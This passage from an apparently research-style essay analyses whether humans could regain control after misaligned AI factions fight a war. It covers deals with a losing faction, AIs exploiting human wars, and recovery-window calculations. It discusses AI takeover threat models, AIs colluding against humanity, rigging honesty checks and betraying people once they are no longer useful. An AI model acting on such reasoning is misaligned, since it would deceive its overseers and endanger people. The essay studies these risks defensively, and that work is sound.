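Another participant, elifland, thought people's ability to work out how to evaluate alignment mattered more than their ability to build an aligned AI themselves. A misaligned AI that had found a good evaluation method would have to hide it from them. The best evidence might therefore come from before the war: training records, independent test results, and copies of trusted older models kept offline. Survivors could compare the AI's weights with a stored copy to check that it was the same model, but that would not help if the original had been misaligned.

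Damaged institutions could also limit how much they need to trust an AI by letting it advise on repairs without controlling the machinery, and by asking engineers to check a few of its plans in full. They would lose much of the AI's speed, so this works better when no hostile faction is about to recover.

### Bargaining with a losing faction

A faction that is about to lose has reason to bargain with people. It may know where its rival's remaining hardware is, and it could trade that information for protection or a small amount of compute. Readers of *AI 2027* argued about a harder case, in which several misaligned AIs are still strong and each could bargain with the others instead of with humans.

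Lukas Finnveden, who has written about cooperation with misaligned AIs, expected such AIs to join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not make a deal with people instead. One AI that changed sides could expose all the others. Davidson thought people might make better partners because they are committed to upholding their legal institutions. An AI planning a takeover is already lying and breaking the law, so its partners have reason to doubt its promises. Davidson compared this to revolutionaries who turn on one another once they have undermined the rule of law.

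Finnveden favoured offering deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. The AIs could probably find ways to communicate with each other, and people were unlikely to offer them a large share of all future resources. People would also eventually be unable to judge an accusation that a particular AI was misaligned. And the AIs would not have to rely on promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

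Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that a small share might satisfy an AI that gained little from having more. A plot might also leave evidence that people could understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy its weights out of a company. But he accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while people might well not. Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make a large enough offer, even if doing so would save them.

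GideonF, another participant, imagined three misaligned AIs that might divide the reachable universe equally, and suggested that people could offer one of them 80 per cent for defeating the other two. An AI that wants as much as it can get, and is sure of getting a third without the deal, should accept if it sees at least a 42 per cent chance that people will win with its help and then keep their word. Thane Ruthenis objected that the AI would have no reason to keep its own word, because people couldn't enforce the deal and it could rig any tool it gave them for checking its honesty. In Ruthenis's view, it would betray people as soon as they were no longer useful.

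A war that exhausted the factions would change several of these arguments. A beaten faction might no longer have a third of the universe to fall back on, because its rival was about to destroy it, and it would have less power to betray people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* similarly argues that in peacetime, misaligned AIs too weak to take over may settle for less, while stronger ones would ask for a large share of control.

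The war would also damage the courts and governments that Davidson relied on to make people's promises believable. A faction might reasonably ask which of five quarrelling provinces would honour an agreement in ten years. A commenter on Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* raised the same worry about AI companies, which cannot guarantee they will have the power to keep long-term promises.

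Short exchanges would avoid much of this. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Survivors could give a faction a week's electricity for the location of one hidden site, visit the site, and then decide whether to continue. The payments could be small. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that about 10 cents a day could be enough for a misaligned AI that strongly preferred a certain gain to a gamble. A faction that had just fought a world war was probably not that cautious, although losing might make it more so.

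A faction would need some reason to believe an offer from humans. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI sees, so an AI inside a company can hardly tell a real offer from a test. A faction with its own cameras and drones could check for itself. It might also remember how people had treated AIs before the war. This is one argument for the proposal in Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which is meant to help AIs trust what companies tell them.

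The greatest danger of a deal with a losing faction is that it revives the faction. People who helped it defeat its rival would then face it alone, and it would know more about them than before. They could reduce this risk by offering electricity or safety, which they could withdraw, and never chips or weapons. If they needed the faction's help badly enough to arm it, they would probably be too weak to regain control anyway.

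### When AIs wait for people to exhaust one another

AIs could also be the third party that gains from a war between people. Two countries might fight until neither could control the AI systems that ran their factories, hospitals and weapons. A misaligned AI would then have an opportunity to take power from both.

In some ways an AI would suit this role better than people do. Copies of its weights need no food, and it could wait for years. Armies would also let it in, because each would want the best planning software and drones it could get. The misaligned AIs in the AI Futures Project scenario hope for a war of this kind. In RAND's exercises, players who blamed China for the cyberattack were ready to move against China while the AI agents were still spreading, which suggests how a mistake could start such a war.

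People who hope to benefit from a war between AIs should expect at least some AIs to have considered using a war between countries to weaken humans. This would be a serious risk for an AI that still depended on people, because armies would bomb power stations and chip factories, and the technicians who maintained its hardware might be conscripted or killed. Such an AI might prefer a long period of tension in which both countries kept building data centres and handing over more decisions to it. A self-sufficient AI could survive the war, but would have less need of it.

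## Who would rebuild first

Surviving people would need time to find hidden hardware, restore services and agree among themselves. A surviving faction would use the same time to repair itself, so each side would be racing to recover before the other.

### How long the window stays open

Suppose a surviving faction keeps a share R of its pre-war capacity and becomes too strong to challenge once it recovers to a share K. If its capacity doubles every T years, the window for humans to regain control lasts T × log₂(K/R) years, where log₂(K/R) is the number of doublings needed to get from R to K.

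If, for illustration, R is 5 per cent and K is 40 per cent, the faction has to double three times, from 5 per cent to 10, then 20, then 40. That takes three years if it doubles once a year, and nine months if it doubles every three months.

Extra destruction gives people little additional time, because halving the faction's remaining capacity adds only one doubling to its recovery. To stretch the three-year window to six years, the war would have to leave the faction with about 0.6 per cent of its capacity instead of 5 per cent. Slowing its growth to one doubling every two years would have the same effect.

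K depends on what people have left, and they could raise it by rebuilding too. If their own strength doubles every H years, the window becomes log₂(K/R) divided by (1/T − 1/H). Japan's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year in the 1960s, doubling about every seven years. Matching that rate would stretch a three-year window to only three and a half years. An aligned AI that rebuilt as fast as the faction would make far more difference, because the faction would never catch up.

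The formula assumes the faction starts growing at once. If it had to spend a year clearing rubble and restoring power first, people would gain a year. But a faction can skip doublings by restoring power to chips that survived the war, so R should include any hardware it could quickly restart or capture.

### Recovery after past wars

Defeated countries have often recovered surprisingly fast given the damage they suffered. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *The Costs of Major Wars*, compared countries' strength after major wars with projections based on their prewar growth. In their 32 cases, winners and neutrals neither lost nor gained much. Losers fell behind at first, but the effects of defeat had faded after 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

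Bombed cities showed a similar pattern. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed about half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that most of these cities regained their former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. Nagasaki returned to its earlier growth path by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975.

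There are good reasons not to rely on the phoenix factor. The losers of 1945 rebuilt during a worldwide boom, with American aid and open export markets. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena found in 2008 that countries make up only part of the output they lose in civil wars. Steven Brakman and colleagues found that bombed cities in West Germany recovered their relative size but those in East Germany did not, which suggests that recovery depends on the government and economy around a city. The Japanese result is also about cities' shares of the population. People could move back to Osaka from undamaged villages, but a whole planet has no outside population to draw on.

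Even if the phoenix factor holds, recovery would take 15 to 20 years, several times longer than a three-year window. People could act before recovering fully, but they would have to act before they were even close to full recovery.

The phoenix factor may also describe machines better than people. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that devastated countries recover quickly because the survivors keep their skills, and because most of what an enemy destroys would soon have needed replacing anyway. A faction with one intact copy of its weights keeps all its skills and doesn't have to raise children to replace its dead.

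### How fast machines could multiply

Factories today multiply slowly, partly because each new one needs workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Binder combines US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, with records of the buildings and equipment each industry uses and how fast they wear out. From these, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything it made.

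In a simplified economy with only one industry, machines worth 100 might produce new machines worth 80 a year, after replacing those that wear out. If the new machines are put to use immediately, the stock of machines doubles in about ten months.

Binder's full calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, accounts for the cost of robots and computers, poorer ores and construction delays. The economy doubles in nine months if factories run around the clock, and in 1.2 years if they run at the pace of a national emergency. If part of the output goes to consumption, the range is 1.2 to 2.2 years. None of this requires new technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets the machines switch to faster ways of producing the same goods, and gives a central estimate of four to eight months. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, also concluded that a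 robot economy using existing physical technology could copy itself about once a year, and they expected it to speed up after that.

These rates describe an economy already built for growth, with far more mining, metalworking and machine-building than any country has now. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of output to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, so a faction that took over the remains of an ordinary economy might need six years to quadruple its power supply. A faction that had built its own robot industry before the war, and kept some of every part of it working, could grow much faster.

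A faction under threat would also have to spend some of its output on defence. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of what it makes would double every 20 months. If survivors could force a faction to guard every mine and power line, they would slow its growth even if they won no battles.

Power stations would be the most useful targets. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because a power station takes a long time to produce enough to pay for its own replacement.

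Chip-making is the most disputed part of Binder's estimate. A reader of *Part 1* argued that advanced chip factories would probably be the main limit on growth because they are so complex and take so long to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of all the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for the delays by building more chip factories at once. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips might be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones.

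Binder's reply is weaker for a faction recovering from a war. *Part 1* is about how fast an economy could grow once it has the right mix of industries, but a faction that has lost its only source of advanced chips does not have that mix. Building one factory takes at least two years, and building ten at once does not make the first one open sooner. The faction could still expand its mines, power stations and robot factories in the meantime with the chips it already had.

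### What the growth of computing depends on

The world's computing power has recently grown about as fast as Binder's robot economy would. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold, doubling about every five and a half months.

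A faction that doubled every nine months would take a little over two years to grow from 5 to 40 per cent and close the window. But that pace depends on today's chip industry and its workers, which a war would threaten. The pace has also varied a good deal even with the industry intact. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5 times a year since.

Robot production is at an earlier stage. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, production across all types of robot doubles about every three years. Humanoid production doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gear units that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. This limit matters little while suppliers can expand, but if a war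 destroyed the few factories that made the gears, a faction might be unable to build robots even with plenty of chips and steel.

### Machines that cannot make chips

If an AI faction cannot make chips without people, its recovery need not end humans' chance to regain control. The faction can restart old chips and capture others, but after that its stock only shrinks, by 3 to 9 per cent a year at the failure rates in Meta's records.

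Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that such a faction has chips equal to 5 per cent of its pre-war capacity and can capture at most another 10 per cent. If people can challenge it at anything below 40 per cent, they will always be able to do so. But if they can challenge it only below 10 per cent, they lose the chance once it has captured those chips. So survivors would need to secure or destroy idle chips quickly even if the faction could never make its own.

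A faction might also improve its software to get more out of a fixed number of chips, or use them to work out how robots could run a chip factory. Both would be harder with few chips, but the faction might still become able to make chips without people within a few years, and people who assumed it would always need them could lose their chance to regain control.

### How long people would take

People could run out of time even if no machine was growing. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, describes recovery as another kind of race. Survivors would live at first on stocks of food, fuel and spare parts, and on machines that were wearing out. If production caught up with consumption and wear before the stocks ran out, the economy could sustain itself. Otherwise it would keep shrinking. OTA expected such a decline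 to continue for some years after an all-out attack, adding to the damage from the explosions.

The kind of damage matters as much as the amount. If an attack on missile silos and other nuclear forces spared the economy, OTA thought it would only slightly impair the country's ability to grow, at worst. An attack on oil refineries with just ten missiles would be much harder to recover from. OTA expected restoring an adequate supply of fuel to take years, partly because the attack would kill many of the people who knew how to build and run refineries.

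Something similar to each case could happen in a war between AI factions. If the war spared factories, the winner would be free to grow, but the loss of chip plants and their engineers could delay its growth for years.

Cold War studies were fairly hopeful about eventual recovery from a nuclear war. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected hardship at first but found nothing in history to justify pessimism about eventual recovery. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a review of American research, concluded that years of study had found no single factor that would rule recovery out, but that nobody could prove it would happen. The biggest unknowns were how people would behave and whether political and social order would hold. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, set a demanding standard, counting an economy as viable only if it could permanently support its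 population and maintain its buildings and equipment.

For a race against machines, eventual recovery is not enough. If people lost industry altogether, they would need centuries. Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse* estimates how long societies have taken to get through three stages:

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | About 2,000 years, or 500 after a partial setback |
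| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | About 2,500 years |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | About 500 years |

Jehn's total is about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500), assuming a favourable climate. The last stage can be much shorter with help. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, using technology that other countries had developed. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such countries to learn from, though they might have books and machines.

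Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question for the Forethought Foundation, gives more weight to what survivors would inherit. Screws, engines, generators and written knowledge would let them rebuild perhaps 3 to 90 times faster than people first industrialised. Rodriguez's best guess is that rebuilding would take 100 to 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000. These figures apply only if people failed to rebuild within the first five to ten years and then lost the skills they needed. Rodriguez drafted the work in 2019 and 2020, but later warned that parts of it were probably wrong and had come to think lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change.

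The first decade therefore matters most for human recovery even without a hostile AI, because engineers and mechanics who remember how things worked are still alive and much of the equipment can still be repaired. A self-sufficient AI faction would probably regain its strength well within that decade, so survivors who had lost their industry would have no realistic chance of catching up.

### Three wars from start to finish

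The outcome of the race depends on the winner's remaining strength, what people have left, and how long people need, all of which change with the scale of the war. The figures in the following examples are invented. Before the war, the winner has a strength of 100, and people, with whatever machines and weapons they control, have a strength of 50. The winner can rebuild without people and doubles its strength every year. People can challenge it only while they are stronger than it is, so K equals the strength they have left.

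In a limited war, two factions fight over a few regions but spare each other's largest factories. After four months, one of them surrenders half its data centres. The winner still has a strength of 70. People have lost some power stations and ports, which leaves them with a strength of 45. They could organise themselves within six months, but the winner is already stronger than they are, so they never get a chance to regain control.

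**A heavy war.** The factions fight for over a year and destroy most of each other's data centres, robot factories and power supplies. The winner is left with a strength of 5. Despite famine and blackouts, several governments still function, with a combined strength of 20. The winner needs two doublings to match them, which takes two years. The governments need 18 months to find and secure the winner's sites, so they finish six months before it catches up.

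In a near-total war, the factions use nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and almost nothing is left of either side's industry. The winner has 1 unit of industry, while scattered groups of people have 2 between them. The winner catches up in a year, but people need perhaps 20 years before they can do more than feed themselves.

The table adds two wars that fall between these three, and a second set of windows for a faction that doubles every six months.

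| War | Winner keeps | People keep | Time people need | Window if the winner doubles yearly | Window if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 70 | 45 | 6 months | None | None |
| Moderate | 20 | 30 | 12 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Heavy | 5 | 20 | 18 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Very heavy | 2 | 8 | 4 years | 24 months | 12 months |
| Near-total | 1 | 2 | 20 years | 12 months | 6 months |

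If the winner doubles once a year, people succeed only after the heavy war. After the two lighter wars, the winner is too strong from the start or recovers too soon, and after the two more destructive ones, people are too damaged to use the time they have. People therefore need a middle level of destruction to succeed. If the winner doubles every six months, they fail at every level of destruction.

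The middle band also depends on the machines losing a larger share of their strength than people do. People start at half the winner's strength, so they have to keep more than twice as large a share of their own to come out ahead. In the heavy war the winner keeps 5 per cent and people keep 40 per cent. If people had also kept only 5 per cent, they would have had 2.5 against the winner's 5, and there would have been no window. Attacks on shared grids, ports and food supplies would make a window less likely by increasing people's losses.

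The result for the near-total war is the least certain of the five, because the formula assumes that the faction can grow at all. A faction with a few hundred robots and no spare parts would also be in the race that OTA described. If its robots wore out faster than it could replace them, its strength would fall from 1 towards zero.

People might then regain control simply by outlasting the machines. At a steady failure rate of 3.3 per cent a year, only about 3 or 4 per cent of a stock of chips would still work after a century, and few of the servers housing them would last that long. Survivors who had gone back to farming could rebuild over the following centuries with no working AI to compete with them. That would count as regaining control, but nobody alive during the war would see it, and the survivors' descendants would still have to avoid building dangerous AI again.

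### What changes the result most

Changing one assumption at a time in the heavy war shows how easily the outcome can flip. People need 18 months in every row.

| Change to the heavy war | Window | Do people finish in time? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 months | Yes |
| Winner keeps 2.5 instead of 5 | 36 months | Yes |
| Winner keeps 10 instead of 5 | 12 months | No |
| People keep 10 instead of 20 | 12 months | No |
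| Winner doubles every 20 months | 40 months | Yes |
| Winner doubles every 4 months | 8 months | No |
| Winner cannot make chips without people | No fixed end | Probably |

The length of the window depends most on whether the machines can rebuild without people, and how fast. Both doubling times in the table come from Binder's work. The 20 months are for an economy that reinvests half its output, and the four months are the fast end of the estimate that allows better production methods. The window is 8 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one. If the machines still need people to make chips, the window may not close for many years. How much strength the winner keeps matters less, since a fourfold difference, from 2.5 to 10, only moves the window between 12 and 36 months.

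The next factor is how long people need to rebuild. Governments with a plan, a register of chips, and engineers who could still work without AI might need much less than 18 months. Quarrelling provinces without working telephones might need much longer, and if they took 25 months, they would be too late even in the heavy-war case with no other assumptions changed. People can act before a war to shorten this time, but they may have little influence over how well the factions fight.

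Delay gives a faction time to rebuild. One that doubles in strength every year is four times as strong after two years, so a force that could have beaten it easily at the start might lose badly by then. But people who attacked too early might find the faction still strong, so the less sure they were of R, the harder it would be to choose when to attack.

### A published estimate for comparison

No published forecast gives the odds of people recovering after a war between AI factions. The closest comparison is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It supposes that by 2070 someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. It estimates how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe,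 and whether humanity would recover.

| Outcome | People lose control of an AI | People keep control but AI contributes to a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% |

On these figures, about 36 per cent of the catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI are recoverable, compared with about 64 per cent of the others. The others include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more deadly.

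The essay calculates its total from public forecasts on the website Metaculus, which gave a 38 per cent chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe if one occurred. It then divides the total among 16 scenarios, according to how intense competition is, how quickly AI improves, whether one or several powerful AIs exist, and whether they are aligned. For each scenario, the essay gives a judgement of how likely people are to lose control and how likely they are to recover.

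In making these judgements, the essay assumes that recovery is less likely with several powerful AIs than with one. The fisherman argument assumes the opposite, at least when the AIs fight each other to exhaustion. The essay does not model such a war, so its figures cannot show which view is right. They do mean that anyone who starts from the 36 per cent should not raise it merely because a scenario has several AIs. They would need a specific reason to think that the war had left the AIs weaker than the surviving humans.

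The essay also sets a much looser standard for recovery than rebuilding before a faction does. It counts a worldwide dystopia as unrecoverable only if humanity has less than a 50 per cent chance of returning to its earlier level within 1,000 years. By that standard, humanity would have recovered if survivors rebuilt industry over five centuries after the machines had broken down, though they would have missed any window measured in months. But the essay suggests that killing 95 per cent of people could cause a lasting collapse, because the survivors could not reach the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery. If that is right, people might not recover from a war that deadly even if every machine stopped working.

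The figures are rough. The essay uses single best guesses instead of ranges, and it warns that its main claims were not thoroughly tested for lack of time. It also mentions that reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's earlier report on AI risk gave estimates that differed by about six orders of magnitude, despite all using the same framework.
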